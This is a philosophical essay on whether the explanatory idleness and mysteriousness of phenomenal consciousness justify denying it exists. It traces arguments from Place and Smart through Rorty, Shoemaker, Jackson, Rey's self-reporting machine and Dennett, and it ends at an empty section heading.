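# Whether the mysteriousness of phenomenal consciousness and its explanatory idleness justify rejecting its existence

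## What the argument claims

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience. A mental state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state, in the phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. Most philosophers are phenomenal realists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness exists, whether or not it turns out to be physical. A minority denies that it exists, on the grounds that nobody has explained it in physical terms and that it doesn't seem to be needed to explain anything, except perhaps why people believe in it. Parts of this argument go back to the 1950s.

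Phenomenal consciousness is usually explained by example. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), David Chalmers lists the felt quality of redness, the sound of a clarinet, the smell of mothballs, pains, mental images, the feel of an emotion and the stream of conscious thought. By contrast, a person's belief that Paris is in France has no feel when they are not thinking about it, an example from Chalmers's *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018). The word "conscious" also has senses that nobody in this dispute contests. People are conscious when they are awake, and conscious of a traffic light when they can report it and act on it. Ned Block named this availability for report, reasoning and action "access consciousness". Someone who denies phenomenal consciousness can agree that people see traffic lights, stop at them and talk about them afterwards, but denies that seeing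 the light also has a felt quality.

### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the problem of explaining why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. He contrasted it with the "easy problems", such as explaining how a brain tells stimuli apart, focuses attention, reports its own states or differs between sleep and waking. These are easy only by comparison, and Chalmers thought they might take a century or two to solve. But it is clear what a solution would be, because each concerns a function, and finding the mechanism that performs a function explains it. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this kind of explanation with the gene. A gene is whatever transmits hereditary traits, and stretches of DNA do this, so genes are stretches of DNA. Anyone who still asks why DNA is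 a gene has misunderstood the word. Chalmers holds that experience cannot be explained this way, because no description of what an experience does seems to capture what it is. A scientist could explain how a brain sorts, stores and reports the colour red, and one could still sensibly ask why any of this feels like something.

The explanatory gap is an older statement of much the same difficulty. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Before modern physics, people knew heat by what it does, such as making mercury expand and some gases rise. Once physics shows how moving molecules do these things, nothing about heat remains to explain. The claim about pain explains how a pinprick leads to a withdrawn hand, but not why the firing of C-fibres should feel the way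 pain feels, or feel like anything. David Papineau draws a contrast with water in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, saying that nobody who has learned that water is H2O goes on to ask why there is water where there is H2O. Levine considered the reply that some facts have no further explanation, as may be true of the strength of gravity. He answered that we expect such facts at the most basic level of nature, whereas consciousness appears only in highly organised systems. He did not conclude that materialism is false, because he took the gap to be in what we can make intelligible, which need not mean there is a gap in the world.

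### The premises

This resistance to physical and functional explanation is what "mysteriousness" means here. The argument against phenomenal consciousness combines it with explanatory idleness, a thing's not being needed to explain anything, except perhaps our judgements about that thing. With its steps separated, the argument runs:

1. Phenomenal consciousness resists explanation in physical or functional terms.
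2. Nothing outside our judgements about phenomenal consciousness calls for it as an explanation.
3. We can explain those judgements without it as well.
4. We should discard a thing that resists explanation and that explains nothing.
5. So we should discard phenomenal consciousness.

Premise 1 rests on the hard problem and the explanatory gap. The clearest grounds for premise 2 come from Chalmers, who rejects the conclusion. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he considers behaviour that we would expect to have to explain by mentioning a feeling, such as reaching for a book, sighing at an exquisite movement in a concert, or snatching a hand from a flame. He argues that an account of what the brain registers and how it responds is enough to explain the behaviour in each case. The feeling of pain may well accompany the withdrawal of the hand, and it is natural to cite it, but he holds that a more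 basic explanation that leaves it out is always available.

Premise 3 extends this to what people think and say about experience itself. A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about one's own experience ("I'm having a red sensation now") or about consciousness in general ("Sensations are mysterious"). The term identifies a judgement by its causes and its effects on thought and behaviour. Chalmers describes it as what remains of a belief after subtracting any felt quality. Without this stipulation, premise 3 would be much harder to defend, since some philosophers think that a belief about an experience contains the experience as a part.

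Discussions of this premise rely mainly on two tools. One is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. As the essay *Varieties of Causal Closure* points out, the clause "that has a cause" leaves room for events that may have had none, such as the big bang, and the word "sufficient" excludes cases in which a physical cause contributes but needs non-physical help. Speaking and typing are physical events, so if closure holds, physical causes are enough to bring about every keystroke when someone types "Consciousness cannot be reduced to anything physical".

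The other tool is the zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that lacks phenomenal consciousness. *Zombies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that such a creature behaves exactly as its conscious original does, and that hardly anyone thinks zombies exist. Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin, who writes at length about the mysteries of consciousness and argues with zombie materialists that they cannot do justice to experience. Something in the twin's brain explains this behaviour, and it cannot be experience, because the twin has none. Chalmers's brain is physically identical, so the same explanation covers him. An explanation that would hold unchanged for a zombie therefore does not rely on experience at any point. A second, more contentious use of zombies starts from the claim that they are possible, not merely conceivable, and infers that physicalism, the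 view that everything is physical or made up wholly of the physical, is false. The argument against phenomenal consciousness does not need that inference.

Memory is not idle just because a neuroscientist could in principle explain a person's actions neuron by neuron without mentioning it. Chalmers's reason is that a full account of the neurons already contains the facts about memory, just as explaining a man's wish for a girlfriend by saying that he is male and unmarried already includes the fact that he is a bachelor. Experience cannot be part of the explanation in this way if no physical description implies it. Premise 1 therefore supports the charge that experience is idle, and it keeps the argument from also eliminating temperature, memory and most other ordinary things, which physical descriptions imply even when they don't name them.

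Explanatory idleness also differs from epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. Epiphenomenalism is a claim about causes, whereas idleness concerns what an explanation has to mention. Chalmers thinks idleness is a problem even for philosophers who give experience a causal role. He argues that as long as a zombie is conceivable, there is an account of the behaviour that leaves out experience.

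Premise 4 applies most plainly outside philosophy of mind. If psychology and social history can explain why people believe in gods, and misperception can explain reports of alien spacecraft, then those beliefs and reports no longer support the existence of gods or alien spacecraft. *Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak 2018) presents one version of this idea, in which felt qualities have no detectable effects. Chalmers calls the comparison with gods the most powerful argument for denying consciousness or reducing it to something else, but he rejects it.

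### What each strength of idleness supports

Premises 2 and 3 are separable, and it matters a good deal whether one accepts both. Weak idleness is the claim that phenomenal consciousness explains nothing except our judgements about it, while strong idleness holds that it does not explain even those.

Under weak idleness, consciousness can still explain our judgements about it. People say that they are in pain, wonder whether others see colours as they do, and write books about the hard problem. If the best account of these facts mentions felt pains and felt colours, there is a reason to believe in them, just as an astronomer has a reason to believe in an unseen planet that shows itself only in the wobble of one star. Having only one kind of effect is no reason to think a thing is unreal. But if weak idleness is true, all the evidence from behaviour depends on these judgements, so if they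 turn out to have some other source, there is no further behaviour to appeal to.

Strong idleness is the claim that our judgements about phenomenal consciousness have a source other than experience. If people would have made the same judgements without any experience, then those judgements are not evidence of experience and give us no reason to think phenomenal consciousness exists. To conclude that we have no reason at all, we would also have to assume that nothing except those judgements could be a reason. A realist who thinks that people know their experiences directly will dispute that assumption.

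Having no reason to believe in phenomenal consciousness does not show that it does not exist. We have no reason to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even, but we should not conclude that it is odd. Chalmers (2018) makes this point about arguments that start from the causes of our beliefs. They conclude that belief in consciousness is unjustified, which is not exactly illusionism, although he thinks illusionism follows naturally once one accepts that conclusion. Irvine and Sprevak distinguish realists, who think that phenomenal consciousness exists, from eliminativists, who think that it does not, and agnostics, who think that we are in no position to know. Strong idleness by itself supports only a move from realism to agnosticism.

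The argument needs a further principle to reach the eliminativist conclusion, and the loose word "discard" in premise 4 hides this need. The usual candidate is simplicity, the rule that if two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer the one with fewer kinds of thing in it. The rule has more force when the extra item fits badly with everything else we know, which gives mysteriousness a second role in the argument. We would have little reason to reject an idle thing that fitted in well, so the case against phenomenal consciousness seems to depend on its being both idle and mysterious. Some philosophers, including Keith Frankish, go further and treat the resistance to explanation as itself a sign of illusion.

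### Denying the thing and dropping the word

"Discard" is also ambiguous in another way. Irvine and Sprevak distinguish entity eliminativism, the claim that something does not exist, from discourse eliminativism, the claim that serious science should stop talking about it, using the concept or organising research around it. A person can hold either without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach denied that atoms exist but wanted physicists to keep talking about them because doing so was useful for prediction. The psychologist B. F. Skinner objected to inner states because he thought they were irrelevant to explaining behaviour, and he said explicitly that he was not objecting that they were unreal.

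The two claims also need different support. To defend the discourse version, one has to show that talk of phenomenal consciousness does harm, for instance by producing disputes that no experiment could settle, and that scientists have a better alternative, since they seldom give up a vocabulary without one. To debate the entity version, the parties must first agree on what phenomenal consciousness would be like if it existed, or they will only be disagreeing about a word. Premises 1 to 4 are an argument for entity eliminativism, and someone who accepts them may still want to keep talking about phenomenal consciousness. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, thinks that scientists might do better to abandon the phrase "phenomenal consciousness", but expects people to go on describing how their experiences feel, much as theatregoers discuss King Lear's anguish. Irvine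 and Sprevak doubt that even scientists need to give up the phrase, since a psychologist who studies children's dreams can speak of unicorns without believing in them.

### Who rejects which premise

Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but seems to because introspection misrepresents brain states. Illusionists accept all four premises and the conclusion, so they have to explain how the false appearance arises.

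The property dualist, who holds that phenomenal properties are real, non-physical properties of physical beings, typically grants the first three premises and denies that the fourth applies, on the ground that experience is a datum, something a theory must account for, and was never a hypothesis. (Dualists who think that experiences push matter around reject causal closure instead, and with it the usual ground for premise 3.)

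Physicalists who are also phenomenal realists usually concede that there is an explanatory gap, but attribute it to the way we think about our experiences. They reply that experience is a brain process that helps cause our judgements, so it is not idle. Other physicalists reject premise 1 outright and expect a functional account to leave nothing unexplained. Most illusionists are physicalists too, so they agree with the physicalist realists about what the brain contains but disagree about whether any of it deserves to be called feeling. This is why their dispute is often sharper than the one either side has with dualists.

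## Sensations that do no work, 1956 to 1988

The biologist T. H. Huxley defended epiphenomenalism in an 1874 address, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata*. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the machinery. William James objected in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that this leaves the fit between feelings and bodily needs unexplained. Burns and suffocation are unpleasant, while food and rest are pleasant to those who need them. We would expect this if feelings guide behaviour and natural selection has kept the useful ones. If feelings guide nothing, burning could have been delightful and breathing an agony without any change in how people behave. Neither man doubted that the feelings exist. In the 1950s, some philosophers began to treat the lack of any causal or explanatory role for sensations as a reason to remove something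 from the list of what exists, and they soon disagreed about what to remove.

### Two uses of Occam's razor

Many philosophers of the time were behaviourists, who analysed talk about the mind as talk about what people do or are disposed to do. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place accepted this analysis for knowing, believing and wanting, but he thought that sensations and mental images had to be inner processes of some sort. He asked whether anyone who admits such processes must be a dualist.

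Place's answer depends on two uses of the word "is". A square is an equilateral rectangle by definition, but one has to look at a table to find out whether it is an old packing case, because "table" and "old packing case" have unrelated meanings. Place held that "consciousness is a process in the brain" is a statement of the second kind. People can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains, just as they could talk about clouds before they knew that clouds are masses of droplets, so this is no objection to his view.

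We observe only that sensations and brain processes occur together, which does not show that they are the same thing. The tides and the phases of the moon also occur together, but they are not the same thing. Place proposed a test based on explanation. We say that lightning is a motion of electric charges because the moving charges directly explain why people see and report a flash. By the same test, sensations are brain processes if brain processes explain what people report when they introspect.

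The physiologist Charles Sherrington had thought such an explanation out of reach, because nothing about the way the sun looks gives any hint of a brain. Place replied that Sherrington had made a mistake he named the phenomenological fallacy. Suppose someone reports a green after-image, the patch of colour that lingers after they look at a bright light. Nothing in front of them or in their brain is green, so it can seem that a green object exists on some private inner screen. Place thought the person is only saying that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light. A physiologist then has no green object to find, and needs only to show that the brain is in the sort of state that green light normally produces.

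Place's test appeals to the fact that brain processes are enough to explain what people say about their experiences, which the argument against phenomenal consciousness later used as its third premise. Place concludes that experiences are those brain processes, while an eliminativist concludes that we can do without experiences. Both accept the same explanation, so it can't settle which of them is right. That depends on how much of what people mean by "sensation" is true of the brain process.

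Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, defended Place's identity claim with an argument Place had not used, Occam's razor, or the rule of simplicity. Smart thought science was on its way to explaining everything about living things, including human behaviour, by how their physical parts are put together. Sensations seemed to be the one exception. If they are merely correlated with brain processes, they must be something further, because "You cannot correlate something with itself." They would then be "nomological danglers", a phrase he took from the philosopher Herbert Feigl. Special laws would tie them to the physical world, but nothing else would depend on them.

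Smart was as bothered by the laws linking sensations to the brain as by the sensations themselves. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but only about simple things such as particles. A basic law about sensations would have to involve a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons, unlike any other basic law in science. He admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith".

At the end of the essay Smart gave a better argument, comparing epiphenomenalism to a theory of the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse. Gosse held that God created the earth about six thousand years ago, complete with fossils, eroded cliffs and twisted strata, as if it had a long history. No evidence could refute this, but Smart objected that it leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as the shape of every pterodactyl bone. He thought epiphenomenalism was in the same position, because no experiment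 could decide between it and the theory that sensations are brain processes, and it adds many laws that one simply has to accept.

Smart's razor favours the brain-process theory only if that theory and dualism fit the facts equally well and no philosophical argument forces us to be dualists, which is why most of the essay answers objections. If a sensation is a brain process, there is no second thing for a law to connect to the brain, so the razor removes the law but keeps the sensation. Smart did say that there is, in a sense, no such thing as an after-image, but he immediately added that there is such a thing as the experience of having one, and he identified that experience with a brain process. *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, written fifty years after the essay, describes his view of the mind as "robustly realist".

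Smart also considered a more radical view. As he read Wittgenstein, someone who says "I am in pain" reports nothing and only gives a sophisticated sort of wince. A human being is then a vast arrangement of particles, with no sensations over and above them. Smart was sympathetic to this but rejected it, because it seemed to him that people who say they have an after-image are making a genuine report.

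The philosopher Max Black had raised the objection that worried Smart most. We can discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star only because the planet has one set of properties that we notice in the morning and another that we notice in the evening. Likewise, to discover that a sensation is a brain process, it seems we must first have picked out the sensation by some property of its own, such as its felt yellowness, and that property has no obvious place in a physical description of the brain. Identifying the sensation with a brain process would then remove an extra thing but leave an extra property. *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties* points out that irreducible properties of brain processes would be danglers just as much as separate mental entities would.

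Smart answered that reports of experience are "topic-neutral", which means they leave open what sort of thing they are about. To say "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" is to say roughly that something is going on in me that is like what goes on when I really see an orange in good light. Similarly, a person can truly say "Someone is in the room" when the doctor is in the room, even if they have never heard of doctors. On this account, people can report an experience without noticing a felt property. Smart thought this also explained why people find raw feels so hard to describe, since the reports are too abstract to describe their character.

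Smart's topic-neutral analysis works only if we can report that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect. Smart wasn't sure that we can, and this was the reply he was least confident of. A dualist will also object that the analysis leaves out the felt quality that made sensations worth arguing about, since a topic-neutral report would be just as true of a creature whose similar states felt like nothing. Later physicalists mostly gave up the analysis in favour of phenomenal concepts, which a person applies to an experience by having or introspecting it. Smart himself abandoned the identity theory for a time in the 1960s, and after returning to it he blamed mental exhaustion for his having left.

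Paul Feyerabend thought that materialists should not have identified sensations with brain processes in the first place. In *Mental Events and the Brain* (1963), he pointed out that an identity can be read in both directions. If sensations are brain processes, then some brain processes are sensations, and they have whatever features make something a sensation. If being non-physical is one of those features, as we ordinarily think, the materialist has conceded that the brain has non-physical features. Feyerabend advised materialists to build a theory of human beings in physical terms, whether or not it fit everyday vocabulary, and to give mental words a new meaning if anybody still wanted to use them. Everyday talk about the mind relies on old beliefs, and he saw no reason why those beliefs could not be false.

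Richard Rorty gave this position its best-known illustration in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965). He imagined a tribe who believe that a different demon causes each disease. Their witch-doctors eat sacred mushrooms and then see the demons beside the patients, a blue one with a long nose beside an epileptic and a fat red one beside someone with pneumonia. We would tell the tribe that there are no demons, that germs cause pneumonia and that the witch-doctors are hallucinating. Rorty thought future scientists might speak about sensations in the same way. If people then asked what they had been reporting all those years when they said they were in pain, the scientists would answer that they had been reporting a brain process.

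Smart and Rorty therefore both think that a person who reports a pain is responding to a brain process, and neither believes in anything beyond that process. They disagree about whether to call it a pain. Smart compares pain to lightning, which is still lightning even though it turned out to be an electric discharge. Rorty compares it to a demon that turned out to be a hallucination and so was never a demon.

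The obvious objection to Rorty is that the tribe posited demons to explain illness and no longer needs them once germs explain it better, whereas people report toothache without having posited it to explain anything. Rorty chose his example with this objection in mind. His witch-doctors see demons rather than infer them, and they report them as directly as anyone reports a pain. People can therefore be mistaken about what kind of thing they are directly reporting, so the fact that they report something doesn't rule out eliminating it.

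Still, we are willing to overrule a witch-doctor but not a sincere person about whether they are in pain. Rorty addressed this difference in *Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental* (1970). He called a belief incorrigible if no accepted procedure would ever make it rational to conclude that it is false, given that the person holds it. He thought that incorrigibility is what makes thoughts and sensations mental, and that it is a fact about our practices. Smart had already suggested that we have adopted a rule of normally accepting what people say about their own experience, because we have no better test. Rorty went further and concluded that the rule could change. If instruments that read the brain became reliable enough, people might begin to trust them over sincere reports, and beliefs about sensations would lose their special standing. Nothing would then be mental in Rorty's sense,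 and we might say that nothing ever had been.

This shows that the authority of first-person reports may be less secure than it looks, but not that there is nothing it is like to have a toothache. A phenomenal realist can agree that people sometimes make mistakes about their pains, and that a scanner might one day correct them, because the realist defines phenomenal consciousness by how it feels and not by who has final authority about it. Rorty's comparison is also weaker at one point. The witch-doctor's hallucination explains why there seemed to be a demon when there was none. Someone who denies that there are pains must likewise explain why there seem to be pains, and many people think that if there seems to be a pain, it already hurts.

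### Whether anyone could know about idle qualia

Smart had rejected epiphenomenalism because it was extravagant. If the argument in Shoemaker's *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975) works, epiphenomenalists have a worse problem, because they could not know that the extra felt qualities of experience, called "qualia", exist.

Shoemaker was defending functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it affects other mental states. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had objected that a state might stand in all the relations that pain stands in and yet have no felt quality. This is the possibility of "absent qualia". Shoemaker's reply goes as follows:

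1. Pain affects behaviour, and it also gives rise to beliefs about how it feels. A person in pain typically believes that they have a sensation of a certain unpleasant quality.
2. A state that is functionally identical to pain must produce the same beliefs. Someone in that state would believe just as firmly that they were in felt pain.
3. Such a person's behaviour and introspection would therefore both indicate felt pain, whether or not their state had any felt quality.
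4. An examination of their brain would not help. It might reveal a physical difference between them and us, but in order to count the difference as evidence we would have to know already that our own states have felt qualities, and we have only behaviour and introspection to go on.
5. So if absent qualia are possible, nobody can know that anyone's states have qualia, including their own.

Shoemaker thought it absurd to suppose that people are talking about something unknowable when they say how they feel. He concluded that absent qualia are impossible, and that anything with the full functional role of a felt pain is itself a felt state. But he allowed that the particular quality might vary. Two people who behave alike might see colours in systematically different ways, so that grass looks to one the way tomatoes look to the other.

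An eliminativist can also accept the conclusion of Shoemaker's argument instead of treating it as absurd and rejecting a premise, as Shoemaker does. Shoemaker recognized this, writing that if felt quality really were irrelevant to all knowledge of minds, it would be "just good sense" to deny that pains must have it.

In 1980 Block replied that the possibility of a substitute for qualia doesn't show that qualia have no effects. A counterfeit coin can work a vending machine, but that doesn't show that real coins play no part in working it. Similarly, felt quality could produce a person's beliefs about their pain even if something unfelt could produce the same beliefs in another creature. This seems right, and it weakens the case against absent qualia. It doesn't help an epiphenomenalist, because it assumes that qualia produce beliefs. If qualia have no physical effects and beliefs are brain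 states, qualia play no part in producing anyone's beliefs about them.

The other weak point in the argument is Shoemaker's openly stated assumption that a feature would be totally unknowable if it made no difference to anything a state causes. He said that this amounts to assuming a causal theory of knowledge, on which knowing about a thing requires being affected by it. He added that on a causal theory of reference, the corresponding view about what words stand for, words could not refer to such a feature either. Anyone who thinks that people know their experiences in some more direct way will reject the assumption.

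Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, accepted that qualia make no difference to the physical world but saw this as no reason to deny that they exist. Smart's appeal to Occam's razor depended on there being no argument that forces us to be dualists, and Jackson offered one intended to do so. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about how people see colours from a black-and-white television. Jackson thought it obvious that she will learn something when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical and that physicalism is false. He described the facts she lacked as facts about qualia.

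Jackson believed people were put off qualia because they thought they would then have to say that qualia act on the brain, which sounds like believing in fairies. He therefore argued that qualia need not act on anything physical. His claim was narrower than Huxley's. He said only that the hurtfulness of a pain makes no difference to the physical world, not that pains do nothing, and he left room for the hurtfulness to affect other mental states.

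Jackson considered three reasons for thinking that sensations must affect behavior. The first is that it seems obvious that we avoid pain because it hurts. Jackson compared this to a film in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and the image of John Wayne's head then moves the same way. The fist's movement seems to cause the head's, but the projector and the film produce both. Similarly, one event in the brain could produce both the hurting and the cry.

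The next objection is that qualia evolved, but could not have helped anyone survive if they do nothing. Jackson replied that evolutionary theory predicts only that a trait will be useful or a by-product of something useful. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the weight came with the warmth, which is useful in the Arctic. Qualia may likewise be by-products of useful brain processes.

This explains how there can be qualia that were never useful, but it doesn't fully answer James, who had asked why the feelings that accompany harmful things are unpleasant. We can see why a thick coat has to be heavy, but Jackson gives no comparable explanation of why the brain process that makes people snatch their hands from a fire should come with pain and not delight. If pain has no effects, natural selection could not have favored it, so the epiphenomenalist has to treat the match between pain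 and harm as a lucky feature of the laws connecting brains with qualia, which Smart had found so hard to believe in.

The last objection concerns other minds. We judge from other people's behaviour that they feel pain, and it can seem that behaviour is evidence of feeling only if feeling causes behaviour. Jackson replied that if *The Times* reports that the football club Spurs won, this is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* reported the same result, although neither newspaper copies the other. The reader reasons back from one report to the match that caused it and forward to the other report. An epiphenomenalist can likewise reason back from someone's wince to a brain state and forward to the quale that the brain state causes. Jackson granted that the inference about minds is shakier, but he thought that every theory of mind faces this problem.

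He also imagined a critic who says that qualia, even if nobody can refute them, are an excrescence: "They do nothing, they explain nothing", and nobody understands how they fit into the scientific picture of the world. Jackson answered that this is "perfectly true" but no objection. He argued that evolution gave human beings the understanding they needed to survive, and since qualia are irrelevant to survival, it would be surprising if we understood how they come about. He pictured intelligent sea slugs at the bottom of the ocean, with a successful science suited to their surroundings. The tough-minded slugs wrongly conclude that their science covers everything. Jackson was rejecting the rule that we should discard whatever resists explanation and explains nothing. He could do so as long as the Mary argument gave him a separate reason to believe in qualia.

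Jackson later changed his mind. *Postscript on Qualia* gives his reason, which is close to Shoemaker's. Seeing red leaves a trace in memory, and that trace sustains our knowledge of what seeing red is like when we aren't looking at anything red. A false trace implanted in someone who had never seen red would do the same. Jackson then proposed a rough rule that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. He still rejected the dualist view that non-physical experiences act on the brain, so he held that when Mary leaves the room and learns what red is like, the change in her has purely physical causes. He concluded that what she learns cannot go beyond the physical facts.

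Jackson's newspaper analogy does not explain how anyone could know about qualia. A reader of *The Times* can infer what *The Telegraph* printed only because they know that a match probably caused both reports, and they know this because newspaper reports in general have affected them. If qualia have never affected anyone, nobody could have learned in this way that qualia and behaviour share a cause. The inference requires some prior knowledge of qualia, and the epiphenomenalist has no account of how anyone gets it. Jackson's earlier suggestion that qualia might act on other mental states does not seem to solve the problem. If those states are in the brain, then qualia do affect something physical. If they are not, they can't be what makes a person say or write that qualia exist.

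Jackson had to explain why it seems so clear that Mary learns something non-physical. He suggested that seeing colour gives us information about complicated relations and functions unusually quickly and easily. Such information normally has to be collected, as when a visitor who lands in Chicago combines facts from many sources to find out whether the weather is typical for the time of year. The properties we learn at a glance are usually simple properties of a thing itself, such as its roundness. Since a colour experience also comes at a glance, we seem to be learning about a simple property, and since no physical property matches it, the property seems non-physical.

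He still held that the redness of our reds is real and that enough physical information would imply it, so he did not become an eliminativist. But he had accepted a rule that an eliminativist can use, that we should believe only in what is needed to cause our beliefs about experience. A property dualist who accepts causal closure faces the same difficulty, even without calling qualia idle. Chalmers calls it "the paradox of phenomenal judgement".

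### A machine that insists it is conscious

Georges Rey argued that consciousness does not exist. He first published the argument in *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness* (1983) and returned to it several times. *A question about consciousness* (Rey 1988) begins with Hume's criticism of the old belief in a simple soul that stays the same through all the changes of a life. Rey reads Hume as saying that this belief looks crude once we attend to the details of our mental lives, and that we seem to impose it on them to justify our special concern for our own past and future. Rey thought consciousness might be a similar case, something we believe in for reasons of our own but that a complete account of a human being would not need.

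To support this suspicion, he described a machine and asked what it would lack. Pećnjak (2005), in *How to Eliminate Computational Eliminativism*, lists its parts from a later printing of the 1988 essay. The machine has a formal language in which it can represent what is possible and necessary and can refer to itself and to the present moment. It has rules for forming hypotheses and choosing among them, basic preferences, and rules for choosing actions based on both. It has sensors and some means of acting. It can form beliefs about its own beliefs, and it knows enough English to describe the states it is in, which reliably produce those descriptions.

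The machine's sensors produce sentences about what it observes. It compares these sentences with the predictions of its hypotheses and picks the hypotheses that match best. It then works out which action would best satisfy its preferences, given those hypotheses, and performs it. Because it can represent its own states, it can also keep track of its thoughts, talk about them, and perhaps change them.

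Rey called the last part the Cartesian intuition, after Descartes. The machine is disposed to think that nothing is easier for it to know than its own mind. It insists that no theory or instrument could ever give it reason to believe that it isn't conscious at that moment.

On this argument, a machine with these parts could think, perceive in some sense, monitor itself and insist that it is conscious, yet we would not be inclined to call it conscious. The same sort of theory explains human thought and behaviour, including our insistence that we are conscious. So we do not need consciousness to explain anything people think or do, and by the rule of simplicity we have no reason to attribute it even to ourselves.

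Rey's argument goes further than Smart's. Smart had argued that we need no sensations beyond brain processes to account for what people report, and he assumed that the reports were true. Rey's machine makes the same reports, and by hypothesis they are false. Rey therefore argues for strong idleness, the view that experience explains nothing, including our conviction that we have it. He also doesn't need zombies, which some philosophers doubt we can really conceive of, because his machine can be physically as different from a person as one likes. He does need the theory that explains the machine to explain us too. That was a prediction about psychology when he wrote, since nobody had a complete computational account of human thought.

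Pećnjak questions this step with an example from physics. The formulas for the gravitational attraction between two bodies and the electrostatic force between two charges have the same form, but gravity is not electricity. A computational theory could likewise be true of both a person and a machine and leave out what distinguishes them. The example does show that different things can share an abstract description. But physicists can tell the two forces apart by their behavior, since like charges repel one another and masses do not. If human beings have something that the machine lacks, one would expect it to show up in what they do or say. If it doesn't, the example gives no reason to think it is there.

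The claim that the machine isn't conscious is more doubtful than it first appears. Rey relies on a common reaction to machines, but if consciousness is as obscure as he says, it isn't clear why that reaction should count for much. Pećnjak points out that one can reverse the argument. Human beings are conscious, the machine does everything that matters in the same way, and so the machine is conscious. A functionalist such as Shoemaker, who thinks that whatever has the full causal role of a felt state is felt, would have good reason to prefer this version. Someone could also say that consciousness depends on something biological. They would then have to explain why biology matters when the machine thinks just as well without it, and their only evidence seems to be the difference in consciousness they are trying to establish.

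Others saw Rey's conclusion as too convenient for the theory he held. Smith (1988), in *Rey cogitans*, remarked that consciousness embarrasses functionalism because any function a mental state performs could, it seems, be performed without consciousness. A functionalist would therefore be glad to learn that consciousness doesn't exist. This is a fair warning about motives, but it also grants most of what Rey wanted, which is that consciousness has no function of its own.

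Rey asks which phenomena would be left unexplained if there were no consciousness. Pećnjak answers that consciousness is itself one of the things we want to explain, rather than something we invoke to explain other things. Dreamless sleep is like nothing, whereas a walk through an art gallery is vivid to the person walking, and a theory that leaves out this difference leaves out something everybody knows about. The machine would say the same thing if it had been through a gallery. Pećnjak replies that his words refer to a felt quality, while the machine's refer only to a string of symbols inside it. But that is true only if he has a felt quality, which Rey denies. Pećnjak concedes that he has not put the existence of consciousness beyond reasonable doubt.

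### Dennett's argument from an incoherent description

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, also concluded that there are no qualia, but not because they are idle. To "quine", a joke verb named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is to resolutely deny the existence or importance of something real. Dennett accepted that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denied that any of them are special in the ways philosophers have taken qualia to be. According to the tradition as he described it, qualia are ineffable, so one can't fully convey them to anybody else. They are intrinsic, so they don't depend on their relations to anything else. They are also private, so no outside test can compare one person's with another's, and directly known to the person who has them.

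His method was to describe cases in which these features conflict. In one, you wake up to find that grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. You would probably conclude that someone had inverted your colour qualia overnight. But a surgeon could have produced this in two ways. One is to swap the signals early on, perhaps in the optic nerve, which changes your qualia. The other is to leave those signals alone and alter the links to memory that you use to compare today's colours with yesterday's, which changes only your reactions to your qualia. You could not tell from your experience which operation you had undergone, and would have to ask the surgeon. Yet qualia were supposed to be things that each of us knows directly, without outside help.

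In an argument from idleness, we can describe a thing well enough but have no use for it, so we need the rule of simplicity to conclude that it does not exist. Dennett's argument, if it succeeds, needs no such rule, because nothing can fit a description that contradicts itself, and it would succeed even if there were plenty for qualia to explain. Dennett marked the difference with a passage from Wittgenstein in which each person has a box that only they can look into, and everyone uses the same word for what is in their own box. Wittgenstein says that the thing in the box plays no part in how they use the word, as the box might even be empty, and this is a kind of idleness. Dennett said that his own position might be more radical, since he held that "qualia" does not refer even to a something about which nothing can be said.

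This type of argument works only if people actually rely on the faulty description. Dennett expected realists to say that they mean something more modest, and took as his example a later paper by Shoemaker, in which qualia are just the "qualitative or phenomenal" features by which experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asked what "phenomenal" adds. He could tell by introspection that some of his visual experiences resembled each other in making him think about going to bed, but nobody would call that a quale. He suspected that anyone who tried to explain why not would again appeal to something private, ineffable and directly known.

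Dennett therefore settled for shifting the burden of proof. Biologists no longer let anyone appeal to *élan vital*, the special force once thought to make things alive, without first showing that the phrase has a legitimate meaning, and he wanted the same demand made of anyone who appeals to qualia. This does not prove that every notion of felt experience is confused. A realist can give up ineffability and privacy, and accept that people can be wrong about their own experiences, without yet losing anything that the definition of phenomenal consciousness requires. But such a realist must still say what the felt side of experience is without relying on the features Dennett attacked.

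## The property dualist's reply that experience is a datum, 1996 to 2003

Shoemaker had argued that nobody could know about felt qualities that made no difference to what people believe, and Jackson gave up dualism for much the same reason. Chalmers took the difficulty seriously but thought dualism could survive it. In chapter 5 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he called it the greatest tension facing any theory that does not reduce experience to something physical. He answered that experience is a datum, something each of us has as evidence, whatever turns out to explain what we say about it.

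### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

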